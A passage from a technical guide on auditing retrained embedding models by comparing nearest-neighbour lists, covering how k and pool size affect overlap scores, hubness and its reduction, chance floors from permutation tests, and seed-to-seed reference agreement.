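where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At D = 20, a typical change of 1% gives an overlap of 0.92, a change of 3.5% gives 0.73 and a change of 10% gives 0.32. At D = 5, a change of 3.5% would still leave 0.93. The estimate is a little too high for lists of one or two places, and real embeddings are much less even than this, so the formula is better for the direction of an effect than for its size.

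If every distance changes by the same typical percentage, overlap doesn't depend on k or on the pool size n. Pool size matters when the changes don't shrink in proportion to the distances. At dimension D = 20, for example, making the pool 100 times larger brings the tenth neighbour about 21% closer. A shift that was 3.5% of the distance becomes 4.4%, and overlap falls from 0.73 to 0.66. If k also grows 100-fold, the neighbour list extends to the original distance and overlap returns to 0.73.

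### From 1,024 cases to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues found a much stronger version of this pattern when they compared DINOv2 with OpenLlama. They searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 image–caption pairs in increasingly large pools, up to 15 million pairs. Overlap at 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and overlap at 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they set k to n/100 (10 in the smallest pool and 150,000 in the largest), the score hardly changed.

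Chance agreement explains little of the fall, because subtracting it lowers the score by at most 0.009 in the smallest pool and by almost nothing in the others. The final score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the score expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues are not reassured by that ratio, because two identical spaces would agree at every k, and these two share less than 1% of their closest neighbours.

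They also tested other explanations. Overlap still fell as the pool grew when they chose the best pair of layers separately for each pool size, when they replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words (which raised the scores overall), and when they tried other image and language models. They found the same pattern when they compared video and audio models with a language model in pools of up to 100,000.

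Overlap was much more stable between models that process the same kind of data. As the pool grew to a million, overlap at 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLlama, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. DINOv2 and CLIP, an image model from a different family, agreed less, but their score was also much steadier than the image–text scores. Same-modality overlap fell by at most half over a range of pool sizes in which image–text overlap fell by a factor of 50.

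An auditor's comparison of an old and a new text model is more like the same-modality pairs. But each of those pairs still consists of two different models, and the study includes no model retrained from a new seed or on new data, so the range from 0.35 to 0.62 is not a benchmark for retraining. It does suggest that a larger pool doesn't necessarily ruin the agreement between two related models.

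Overlap depends on the pool's contents as well as its size. In a further test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, pairs of image models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 when the pool had one photograph per class. With twenty per class, they scored between 0.73 and 0.82, because each model could fill its list of ten with photographs of the same class. An archive that gains many decisions of a type it already holds might likewise show higher overlap despite being larger.

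The choice of k/n can also determine whether one model appears better than another. Among 1,024 pairs, stronger language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2 at k = 10. Among a million pairs, that trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = n/100. An office choosing between two replacement models could therefore find a clear winner at one value of k/n and none at another.

### Whether ten neighbours in 1,024 are "local"

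Researchers disagree about whether to call the ten nearest neighbours in a pool of about a thousand local. Gröger and colleagues treat them as local. They compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images and corrected each score for chance. After the correction, the correlation between overlap at 10 and the strength of the language model stayed near 0.85, but the correlation for linear CKA, which compares all pairs of cases, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They concluded that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods but show little sign of converging in their global geometry.

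Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours from a pool of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and their evidence suggests that agreement at this scale reflects broad categories. If so, the local agreement that survived the correction and the global agreement that vanished are two measurements of the same coarse structure. Koepke and colleagues also note that the original Wikipedia captions are terse, which limits how much agreement anyone could find with them.

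In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object to contrasting overlap with CKA, because overlap depends only on which cases are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are. They built a global score that ignores distances. It is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all the cases with the smallest total length. Over the same 204 pairs, the score's rank correlation with overlap at k = 10 was 0.968. When they also required the distances on shared links to match fairly closely, only 39% of the neighbour agreement and 35% of the tree agreement remained.

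The drop supports the claim that models agree much better on which cases are related than on how far apart they are. The correlation is weaker evidence of global agreement than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree links each case to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the tree's links.

Other work supports the view that image and language models share mainly coarse structure. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched image spaces to text spaces without any known pairs. Afterwards, an average of 15% of the captions still lay closer to an image than its own caption did, compared with 50% for a random match. When they matched two text embedding models over 8,192 passages, the correct passage had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.2 for every pair of models. Text models evidently share enough fine structure to identify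 single passages, although these ranks don't measure how many of their ten nearest neighbours agree.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* classifies neighbour lists by k alone, calling lists of 50 or more coarse and lists of ten or fewer fine. Its main experiment gave every photograph the caption of a similar photograph. An estimated 61% of the new captions were wrong according to both annotators. Overlap at 50 still kept about three quarters of its lead over a random pairing, while the rate at which a model ranked the assigned caption first kept about a tenth of its lead. Similarly, a retrained model that confused each decision with a similar one could still score well at a large k.

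The experimental results conflict less than the terms used to describe them. An auditor can avoid the dispute over the word "local" by writing "the nearest 1% of the pool" or "the nearest 0.01%" instead.

### Evidence from retrained word vectors and retrieved texts

The clearest test of k on models that were actually retrained is an old one by Wendlandt and colleagues. They trained GloVe, another early word-embedding method, ten times on a small collection of newspaper text with different random starts, and measured the overlap between runs with different numbers of neighbours. The result was about the same at 10 neighbours as at 100 for both rare and common words, so they used 10 in the rest of the study to save computing time.

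The crowding formula predicts a flat curve when near and far distances change by the same typical percentage. The finding comes from a single vocabulary, with n fixed, and a method that few people would now choose for whole documents. It doesn't show that overlap at 10 and at 100 neighbours will agree for a current model, or that ten neighbours are enough in a pool of a million.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024) found a much less regular pattern across 19 text embedding models. They split the documents of five public search collections into 256-token passages and compared the passages that different models retrieved for the same queries. On a medical collection of about 3,600 documents, they calculated Jaccard similarity at every possible k. For nearly all pairs of models, it peaked at the smallest k, dropped sharply, and then rose to 1 as the lists grew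 to include the whole collection. Models from the same family had clearly higher similarity only at large k, while at small k a model from another family sometimes scored higher.

Some of the unevenness at small k is probably noise. Each score is an average over 25 queries, and at k = 1 every query scores either 0 or 1. If the true agreement were 0.5, the average would have a standard error of 0.10, enough to change the order of many pairs. Rank similarity, which is calculated only from the shared passages, was also highest and least steady at small k, then fell to a low, stable level as k increased.

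Most pairs of models had a Jaccard at 10 below 0.5, and the two largest collections gave the lowest scores. The open model closest to OpenAI's larger embedding model reached about 0.6 on the smaller collections but only 0.18 on the largest, which has 171,000 documents. A mean Jaccard of 0.18 corresponds to a mean overlap between 0.18 and 0.31, or about two to three shared passages out of ten. The collections differ in subject as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

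Caspari and colleagues suspected that different models might retrieve almost entirely different texts from millions of passages. Later results suggest that this depends on the models. Treny Ortega's models still shared 17.5% of their neighbours in the pool of 400,000 papers, and the two sizes of OpenLlama shared about 60% of their single nearest neighbours among a million captions. Total disagreement in very large pools is well documented only for models that process different kinds of data.

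### How each score responds to k and n

The table shows what usually happens to each score when the two models stay the same and any added cases resemble those already in the pool.

| Score | k grows, n fixed | n grows, k fixed | k and n grow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at k | Moves either way at first, and reaches 1 at k = n − 1 | Falls or stays level | Roughly steady |
| Jaccard at k | Follows overlap, at a lower value until both reach 1 | Falls or stays level | Roughly steady |
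| RBO | Longer lists soon stop mattering; a higher p acts like a larger k | Falls or stays level at fixed p | Roughly steady if 1/(1 − p) grows with n |
| Trustworthiness | Falls while k is small compared with n | Rises towards 1 | Roughly steady |

For RBO, the average stopping depth, 1/(1 − p), takes the place of k. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 when the pool grows from 1,000 to 10,000 cases keeps that depth at 1% of the pool.

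Continuity behaves like trustworthiness, and both can move in the opposite direction to overlap. In the idealised example with D = 20 and a shift of 3.5%, enlarging the pool from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers overlap at 10 from 0.73 to 0.66 but raises trustworthiness from 0.998 to 0.99995. The cases that enter the neighbour lists come from lower old ranks in the larger pool, about twice as far below the cut-off in total, but trustworthiness still rises because the largest possible penalty has grown 100-fold. An auditor who saw only the trustworthiness figures would conclude that agreement had improved.

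Raising k can lower trustworthiness while barely changing overlap. In a pool of 1,000 cases where every distance changes by 3.5%, raising k from 10 to 100 leaves overlap at about 0.73 but lowers trustworthiness from 0.998 to 0.97. This happens because cases that newly enter a list of 100 typically ranked about ten times as far below the cutoff as those that enter a list of 10, even though the model has changed by the same amount.

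### Taking k from the audit

The main k should match how people use the neighbour lists. If the search tool shows caseworkers ten decisions, k is 10, whatever the size of the archive. If a fairness audit averages predictions over 25 neighbours, k is 25. Setting k to 1% of the pool because the score is steadier there would mean 500 neighbours in an archive of 50,000, which is more than anyone reads. A larger k makes sense when the finding is about broad groups, for example that the model separates housing claims from disability claims.

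The auditor should then plot overlap against k, from 1 up to perhaps a tenth of the pool, with k on a logarithmic scale and k/n also marked. The curve can explain a low score at the main k. In the earlier example of 40 template letters, overlap was only 0.26 at k = 10, but it would be 1 at k = 39, where each list would hold all the other letters. That rise would show that the order of neighbours changed within the group but the group stayed together. A curve that stayed at 0.26 well past k = 39 would suggest a much larger change.

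White (2024), in *VISTA*, used curves of neighbour overlap against k to check two-dimensional maps of 4,000 captions each. He gave k as a percentage of the pool and subtracted the overlap expected by chance, because raw overlap always reaches 1 when k covers the whole pool. One map's score peaked at 0.273 with k at 5%, and another's at only 0.099 with k at 12%, so the second map was less faithful and did best at a coarser scale. Reducing to two dimensions loses a lot of fine detail, so two versions of one embedding model should agree much better than this at small k.

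White also found that a smaller subset of the data gives a quick estimate of the score. This works if k shrinks in proportion. To estimate agreement on the nearest 1% of a pool of a million decisions, an auditor can draw 10,000 at random and set k to 100. She can't use the same sample to estimate the overlap at k = 10 in the full pool, because k would have to shrink to a tenth of a neighbour. For that figure she has to search the full pool.

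Scores from pools of different sizes should never be compared directly. Suppose (with invented figures) last year's audit reported an overlap at 10 of 0.72 in a pool of 5,000 decisions, and this year's reports 0.65 in a pool of 50,000. The larger pool could account for the whole drop, and subtracting chance would change the two figures by only about 0.001 or less. If the auditor still has both pairs of models, she can rescore them on one common pool. If only the old figure survives, she can draw several random pools of 5,000 from this year's archive, keep k at 10 and average the results. This matches the pool size but not the mix of decisions, so a small remaining difference would still be weak evidence about the models.

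The published score should carry k and n with it, for example "overlap at 10 of 0.71 among 8,400 decisions, the nearest 0.12%".

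## Checking whether hubs distort the score

In most embedding spaces, a few cases, called hubs, appear on the neighbour lists of many others. Hubs can raise the overlap if they are the same cases before and after retraining, and lower it if they differ. The auditor can check for both effects with the lists she already has.

### How a case becomes a hub

A case's k-occurrence is the number of k-nearest-neighbour lists it appears on. The average is always k, because n cases share the n × k places on these lists. A hub has a k-occurrence far above k. An antihub appears on no list, so nobody who looks up another case will find it among the first k results.

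Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that hubs are a general feature of high-dimensional data. They drew 10,000 random points from a cube and listed each point's five nearest neighbours. In three dimensions, the k-occurrences varied about as much as they would if the lists were random. In 20 and 100 dimensions, the distribution had a long tail of points that appeared in very many lists.

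*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains the effect for data that are normally distributed in every dimension. In a high-dimensional space, two random vectors measured from the centre of the data are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between them is then roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre, so a case slightly nearer the centre is also slightly nearer to every other case. With 768 independent dimensions, for example, the squared distance from the centre averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. If a case is two standard deviations below that average, its squared distances to other cases are about 78 smaller than usual, while chance differences in angle typically change a squared distance by only about 55. Deleting such hubs doesn't help, because the next most central cases become hubs instead.

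Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs in any number of dimensions, because no point is more central than another. The more general cause of hubs is uneven density. A case's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where cases are more crowded, so cases in crowded regions appear in more neighbour lists. Real embeddings are unevenly spread even when every vector has length one, as with many current text models. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't remove the hubs, because the larger pool is just as uneven.

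### Three measures of hubness

The most common measure is the skewness of the k-occurrences. If N is a case's k-occurrence and σ is the standard deviation of N over the pool, skewness is the average of ((N − k)/σ)³. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few cases are far above the average.

The Robin Hood index is the share of list places that would have to pass from popular cases to unpopular ones for every case to have a k-occurrence of exactly k. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, give it as

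Σ |N − k| / (2k(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all cases. A few extreme hubs affect it much less than they affect skewness. The third measure, the share of cases on no list, describes the other end of the distribution. The Python package that Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, describe includes the first two, and an auditor can get the third by counting.

In an invented example, a pool holds 1,000 decisions and k is 10. Twenty hubs are each on 200 lists, and the other 980 decisions are each on about six. Skewness is 6.9 and the Robin Hood index is 0.38, but every decision is on at least one list.

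### Hubs in real embeddings

Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in 17 combinations of dataset and embedding model, using lists of each case's five nearest neighbours (k = 5). Without hubs, the most frequently listed 1% of cases would be on slightly more than twice as many lists as the average case, and fewer than 1% of cases would be on none. With DINOv2, the least affected image embedding, the top 1% were on 4.4 times as many lists as the average case, and 10% of cases were on none. With its successor, DINOv3, these figures were 8 to 10 times and 20% to 26%, depending on the dataset. In the worst combination, which used an older image model, they were 16.6 times and 31%.

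Whether hubs are harmful depends on what the distances are used for. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 text fragments from each of three collections. They first treated the ten most probable next tokens as each fragment's neighbours. Skewness was above 40 in every test, but the hubs were tokens such as "the" and the comma, which do follow many texts. On one collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was another token, so removing these hubs would make the predictions worse.

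Nielsen and colleagues then compared the fragments with each other by Euclidean distance, which is closer to what an audit does. Skewness ranged from 3.2 to 43, and the hubs appeared on the neighbour lists of fragments with mostly unrelated meanings. They call these nuisance hubs. The vectors came from models trained to predict text, so an embedding model trained for search may have fewer such hubs.

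Hubness also varies with the texts. Nielsen and Hansen tested four released sentence-embedding models on three collections. Skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on posts from internet newsgroups, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions and answers. An auditor therefore has to measure hubness on her own pool. She then has to read the files that appear most often as neighbours, to distinguish routine decisions that really do resemble hundreds of others from unreasonable neighbours such as blank pages.

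### The shared-hub floor

Suppose two models agree on how popular each case is and on nothing else. Let p_A(j) be the share of the old lists that contain case j, and p_B(j) the share of the new lists that contain it. For any one claim, j is on the old list with probability p_A(j) and on the new list with probability p_B(j). Since the models agree on nothing but popularity, the two events are independent, and j is on both lists with probability p_A(j) × p_B(j). Adding this up over all the cases gives the expected number of shared neighbours, and dividing by k gives the expected overlap:

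shared-hub floor = (1/k) Σ p_A(j) p_B(j)

If every case is equally popular, each share is k/n and the formula gives k/n, which is practically the chance floor.

In the invented example, suppose the same 20 hubs are each on 20% of the lists in both spaces. They contribute 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 shared neighbours per claim. The other 980 decisions are each on about 0.6% of the lists and together contribute 0.04. The floor is therefore 0.84/10 = 0.084, compared with a chance floor of 0.01.

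The formula can also be written with C, the covariance between the old and new k-occurrences, which is positive when the same cases are popular in both spaces:

shared-hub floor = (k/n) × (1 + C/k²)

In the example, C is 737 and the floor is 8.4 times k/n. If popularity in one space is unrelated to popularity in the other, C is 0 and the floor is k/n.

This floor matters mainly when the measured overlap is low. Nielsen and colleagues found 404 hubs among 50,000 fragments in Pythia, with an average k-occurrence of 183. If a second model had the same hubs with the same k-occurrences, the floor would be at least 0.0009. That is more than four times the chance floor of 0.0002 but negligible compared with an overlap of 0.80. For the two sky surveys that Hoy and colleagues compared, the overlap was only 0.022, about seven times the chance floor. Shared hubs as strong as those in the invented example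 could produce that ratio by themselves.

### Comparing one case's old list with another's new list

The auditor can also get the shared-hub floor without the formula. She takes the old list of one case and the new list of a different case, counts the names they share and divides by k. Mismatching the lists removes any agreement about the first case, but a hub that is popular in both spaces can still be on both lists. The average over all such pairs is the floor, apart from a tiny difference because the formula also pairs each case with itself.

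An auditor can shuffle the audited cases and compare each case's old neighbour list with the next case's new one. Shuffling matters because archives are often sorted by date, and decisions made in the same week may resemble each other. Averaging over several shuffles gives a steadier result. If she audits only a sample, she uses the sampled cases' lists and leaves the pool unchanged.

A standard permutation test misses the effect of hubs because it shuffles all the case labels in one space. This changes the names inside each list as well as the case the list belongs to. The 20 hubs in the new space then get the names of 20 random decisions, most of which appear in few lists in the old space, and the average overlap falls back to 0.01. To keep the hubs matched, the auditor needs to swap whole lists between cases without changing their contents.

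Random pairing can still miss hubs that appear on many lists in only one group. Suppose the 1,000 decisions consist of five claim types with 200 decisions each, and each type has four hubs that are on nearly all of its lists. Each hub is again on about 20% of all lists, so the floor is still about 0.08. But two different housing claims share at least the four housing hubs, an overlap of 0.40. Pairing each case with another of the same type would reveal this higher overlap. It includes real agreement about claim types, so it is the right comparison for a finding about specific named neighbours, but too strict for a finding that the model separates housing claims from disability claims.

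### Hubs in one space only

A case that is on many new lists but few old ones can't be a shared neighbour very often. If its k-occurrences are N_A in the old space and N_B in the new one, it can be a shared neighbour for at most min(N_A, N_B) cases. Adding up min(N_A, N_B) over the pool and dividing by n × k gives the highest overlap that the two sets of k-occurrences allow.

If every decision in the invented example was on exactly ten lists before retraining, and the 20 hubs appeared afterwards, the highest possible overlap is 0.62, which is 1 minus the Robin Hood index of the new space. An auditor who measured 0.58 would be close to this maximum, so the new hubs could account for most of the lost neighbours.

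Hubs appear and disappear during training. Nielsen and colleagues measured Pythia at several checkpoints, counting a fragment as a hub if it was in at least 100 lists of ten nearest neighbours. The table gives their results for one collection with Euclidean distance. The last column is calculated from the number of hubs they found and the hubs' average k-occurrence.

| Training step | Hubs | Skewness | Share of list places held by hubs |
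|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 77 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 16,000 | 324 | 15.0 | 12% |
| 64,000 | 484 | 45.4 | 22% |
| 143,000 (final) | 404 | 12.4 | 15% |

At step 512, no fragment was on as many as 100 nearest-neighbour lists, while the hubs at step 64,000 averaged 230 lists each. This difference alone limits the overlap between the two checkpoints to about 0.87. The final model still had many hubs, but the largest was on 887 lists, compared with 4,113 at step 64,000. These counts don't show whether the same fragments were hubs at step 64,000 and in the final model.

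### Extreme vectors under the dot product

A few faulty vectors can have a much larger effect if the search tool ranks by dot product. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) compared a set of vectors with a copy in which they moved 2% of the vectors farther and farther away in random directions. They tested 1,000 artificial points and 10,000 image vectors from a trained model. Although 98% of each set was unchanged, overlap fell almost to 0 with the dot product, while it stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance.

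The dot product of two vectors of length one is at most 1. A vector of length 100 at an angle of 89 degrees to a case of length one is almost unrelated to it in direction, but their dot product is 1.75, so the long vector outranks every genuine neighbour of length one. Under Euclidean distance, the same vector is about 100 away from every case and isn't among the ten nearest neighbours of any of them.

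A single outlier can enter the lists of a vast number of cases, which is how Soares and colleagues explain the collapse. But it takes only one place on each list, so it can lower overlap at 10 by at most 0.1. The smaller test had 20 outliers. About half of them would have had a large positive dot product with any given point, enough to fill most or all of its ten places.

The overlap fell because the outliers were in only one space. If a batch of corrupted files produced the same extreme vectors in both the old and the new model, those files would fill both sets of lists and push the overlap towards 1. The auditor can catch either problem by sorting the vectors by length and checking the longest ones before scoring. Soares and colleagues warn that Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee protection in every dataset.

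### Hubs in the other scores

Hubs affect Jaccard through the same count of shared neighbours. In the invented example with 20 shared hubs, the shared-hub floor for Jaccard is about 0.046.

A hub's effect on rank-biased overlap (RBO) depends on its rank. At p = 0.9, a hub in first place on every list in both spaces adds about ten times as much to the score as a hub in tenth place on every list, although each adds 0.10 to overlap at 10. The auditor can find the floor for RBO by scoring the same mismatched pairs of lists.

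Hubs that exist in only one space affect trustworthiness and continuity differently. Suppose the 20 hubs appear only after retraining. Each new list then contains about four of them, and their old ranks could be anywhere in the pool of 1,000. They push out the old neighbours that ranked seventh to tenth, which now rank just below the cut-off. Overlap is about 0.60, trustworthiness about 0.80 and continuity 0.999. A wide gap between trustworthiness and continuity, in either direction, is therefore a reason to check the k-occurrences.

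Points that are hubs in both spaces raise trustworthiness above its usual baseline of about 0.5, because a hub tends to rank fairly high even for cases that don't have it on their neighbour lists. To measure this effect, the auditor takes the neighbours on one case's list in the new space and looks up their ranks in a different case's ranking from the old space.

### Reducing hubness

Hubness reduction replaces the original distances with adjusted ones that make it harder for popular cases to get onto lists. Local scaling does this by comparing each distance with what is normal nearby. In one version, which Salvy and colleagues describe, μ is the average distance from a case to its own nearest neighbours, and the adjusted distance between cases x and y is

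d(x, y) / √(μ_x × μ_y)

Suppose x has a μ of 0.50. A hub is 0.50 away from x and has a μ of 0.30, because it lies in a crowded region. Another case is 0.55 away and has a μ of 0.50. The adjusted distances are 1.29 for the hub and 1.10 for the other case, so the other case now ranks ahead of the hub. The number of neighbours to average over must also be set. In their experiments, Salvy and colleagues averaged over twice as many neighbours as the score uses.

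Mutual proximity estimates the probability that two cases are each other's nearest neighbours, given how far each usually is from the rest of the pool. A simplified version multiplies two shares. Suppose a hub is closer to x than 99% of the pool is, but x is closer to the hub than only 70% of the pool is. The product is 0.69. Another case with 98% in both directions gets 0.96, so it ranks above the hub as a neighbour of x.

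Salvy and colleagues found that, on average over their test data, the most popular 1% of cases initially had 8.8 times the average k-occurrence. Scaling every vector to length one reduced this to 6.0, mutual proximity to 4.5 and the version of local scaling above to 3.1. Repeating that version ten times, until the average neighbour distance was nearly the same for every case, reduced it to 1.7, and almost every case then appeared in at least one list.

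Mutual proximity can leave the worst hubs in place. In one of Nielsen and Hansen's models, it lowered the Robin Hood index on the newsgroup posts from 0.35 to 0.20 but raised skewness from 8.8 to 21. The remaining hubs were posts that were empty or only spaces. Of 268 such posts, ten were on more than 100 neighbour lists both before and after the adjustment. Reshaping every dimension to a normal distribution and scaling the vectors to length one before applying mutual proximity solved the problem, but in an audit it is simpler to delete the blank documents.

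There is some evidence that the adjusted lists are better. Nielsen and Hansen combined the reshaping with mutual proximity and lowered the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the newsgroup posts by 7% to 9% for all four released models. The error rate barely changed on the two collections where hubness was already low.

The benefit can also depend on k. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) compared embeddings of 150 words for piano playing with a reference based on listeners' descriptions and musicians' groupings of the words. They applied mutual proximity, with a neighbourhood size of eight, to four models. Overlap with the human reference rose by about 20% for k near eight but fell for smaller k. An auditor who reported the adjusted score at only one k could therefore find an improvement or a decline depending on the k they chose.

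As with centring, the main score should match what the search tool does, and the adjusted score should be reported beside it. If a hub is on 200 lists, caseworkers see it whether or not it belongs there, and removing it from the calculation doesn't change what they see. The adjustment should use the same method and settings in both spaces. If overlap rises from 0.60 to 0.78 after the adjustment (all figures here are invented), hubs in one space were probably displacing neighbours that the two spaces would otherwise share. If it falls from 0.12 to 0.05, shared hubs probably supplied much of the original agreement. As the piano study suggests, the adjustment can also change overlap in other ways, so the auditor should check either interpretation against the k-occurrences and the shared-hub floor.

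## Setting the chance floor, the seed reference and the error bars

To interpret an overlap of, say, 0.62 after retraining, an auditor needs to know the typical overlap between two unrelated models and between two models trained by the same recipe. She also needs to know how much these figures would change with a different sample of cases or another training run.

### Shuffling the pairing

For overlap at k, the average chance score is k/(n − 1), but individual chance scores vary around it, and some other scores have no such formula. Gröger and colleagues estimate the whole range by permutation, with a procedure that works for any similarity score:

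1. Calculate the observed score, with each case in one space paired with the same case in the other.
2. Shuffle the case labels in one space, so that most cases are paired with a different case, and recalculate the score. Do this K times, where K is at least 200.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the observed score, from lowest to highest, and take the one at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. This is the critical value, τ. With 200 shuffles it is the 191st of 201 scores.
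4. Rescale the observed score to (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace any negative result with 0.

Perfect agreement stays at 1, and anything at or below the critical value becomes 0. The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of the K + 1 scores (K shuffled and one observed) that are at least as high as the observed score. With 200 shuffles the p-value can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

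The shuffles take little compute because each space's neighbour lists stay the same and only the names change. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles for a pair of layers took 52 milliseconds.

With k at 10 and a pool of 1,001, chance scores average 0.010. If the cases are independent, the chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 and the critical value is about 0.012. Correcting for chance lowers an overlap of 0.80 to 0.798, so the correction hardly matters for two closely related models.

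Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on unrelated random vectors, with 128 to 4,096 cases and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. The calibrated scores stayed at zero, and no more than 5% of the unrelated pairs passed the threshold. When the vectors shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. Subtracting the average chance score worked about as well as using the critical value. Dividing by the spread of the chance scores was less reliable, because their distribution can be lopsided.

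### Why neighbour scores kept their trend

In the same tests, linear CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of cases, approached 0.8 for unrelated vectors with many more dimensions than cases, while overlap stayed below 0.1. Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so each case is similar only to itself, and two unrelated spaces have nearly the same table of similarities. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA is also inflated for related spaces. With the number of cases fixed, it can approach 1 as dimensions are added, even if the true value is far lower.

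In the comparison of 204 pairs of image and language models, part of the rise in CKA with model strength was a rise in the chance score, because larger language models usually have wider and deeper networks. For overlap at 10 among 1,024 items, the chance floor is 0.0098 at any width, so removing it lowers every score by nearly the same amount and preserves the trend.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the strength of the language model. Procrustes similarity measures how well one space fits the other after the best rotation, and unbiased CKA corrects for small samples.

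| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap at 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap at 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, but its scores still showed a clear trend, which disappeared after calibration. The search over layers is a likely reason for the trend.

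### Taking the best of many layers

Each score in that comparison was the highest over all pairs of layers. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 576 would be about three standard deviations above the average. For overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, that would raise the chance score from 0.010 to about 0.013. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real increase should be smaller. In a synthetic test, Gröger and colleagues increased the depth of two unrelated models from 2 layers to 128, and the highest CKA between them rose.

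Their correction applies each shuffle to all layers of a model, searches again for the best pair of layers, and records that pair's score. The observed maximum can then be compared with these chance maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the score.

An auditor can avoid this problem by using the layer that supplies the search tool's vectors. But the problem returns if she tries several values of k and publishes the most favourable one. She would then have to select the most favourable k within each shuffle too.

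### What the guarantee requires

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the cases are exchangeable. That is, if the two spaces were unrelated, every shuffled pairing would be as likely as the real one. Grouped cases can break this condition, for example when an archive holds several decisions about each claimant. Gröger and colleagues recommend preserving the groups by either shuffling cases within each group or exchanging whole groups.

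Restricted shuffles also give a higher floor. Suppose a pool has 1,000 decisions of five equally common claim types, k is 10, and each decision's neighbours in both models all share its claim type. An unrestricted shuffle gives a floor of 0.010, while shuffling within types gives 10/199, or 0.050. Only a score above 0.050 shows agreement on more than claim type. The shared-hub floor accounts for hubs common to both spaces, which neither shuffle does.

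### Why beating chance is too weak a test

All 204 pairs of image and language models scored above chance at the 5% level. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Passing this test is not enough to conclude that an audit of the language model in a pair also holds for the image model.

With a large enough pool, even trivial agreement is statistically significant. In the pool of 1,001, a retrained model with an overlap of 0.02 would easily beat chance, even though 98% of the neighbours had changed.

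Two networks can agree even before they are trained. *To Align or Not To Align* found that the overlap between untrained networks correlated with the overlap between trained ones, at 0.69 over 21 pairs of image-model families and 0.91 over 42 pairs of text-model families. Some of the agreement between an old model and its replacement may therefore come from shared architecture rather than training, and a test against chance can't separate the two.

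### The seed reference

A better standard is the agreement between models that differ only in their random seed. To measure this seed reference, the auditor or developer trains several models with the old recipe and data, builds their neighbour lists with the same settings as in the real comparison, and averages the score over all pairs of models.

Suppose the overlap between the old and the new model is 0.62. If the seed reference is 0.64, the retraining replaced about as many neighbours as a new seed alone would. If the seed reference is 0.90, the new data, architecture or recipe probably had a large effect.

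A rescaled score puts the floor and the reference into one number:

rescaled score = (observed − floor) / (seed reference − floor)

The rescaled score is 0 at chance level and 1 when the old and new models agree as well as two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. With a floor of 0.01, a raw score of about 0.62 becomes 0.97 if the reference is 0.64 and 0.69 if the reference is 0.90. The formula resembles the rescaling by Gröger and colleagues, except that in theirs 1 means perfect agreement.

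### How much the reference can vary

Schumacher and colleagues found that seed-to-seed agreement depends strongly on how the embeddings are made. Of their five node-embedding methods, node2vec and VERSE learn only from the links between a network's nodes, while ASNE also uses the nodes' attributes. DGI and GraphSAGE are neural networks that combine information from neighbouring nodes. The team doubled the number of dimensions repeatedly, from 4 to 4,096, and computed more than 150,000 embeddings in total from the seven real datasets and additional synthetic networks.

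On the real datasets, they measured Jaccard at k over all 435 pairs of the 30 runs in each setting. For node2vec and ASNE, it generally rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at a fairly high value. For GraphSAGE, it rose to a low peak at an intermediate number of dimensions and then fell. VERSE also had low values, which usually peaked at an intermediate number of dimensions. DGI reached high values on three datasets and stayed low on the other four.

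The study plots most of these values as curves but lists some for a network of 2,405 Wikipedia pages. GraphSAGE had a mean Jaccard of 0.196 at 2,048 dimensions, which corresponds to a mean overlap between 0.20 and 0.33. DGI had a mean Jaccard of 0.013 at four dimensions. The paper doesn't state k, so the exact chance floor for these values is unknown.

A second local measure, second-order cosine similarity, takes all the cases on either neighbour list and compares their similarities to the given case under the two models. Except for GraphSAGE, it was generally close to its maximum of 1, even where Jaccard was far lower. This suggests that many of the replaced neighbours were still close to the case and had only just dropped off the list.

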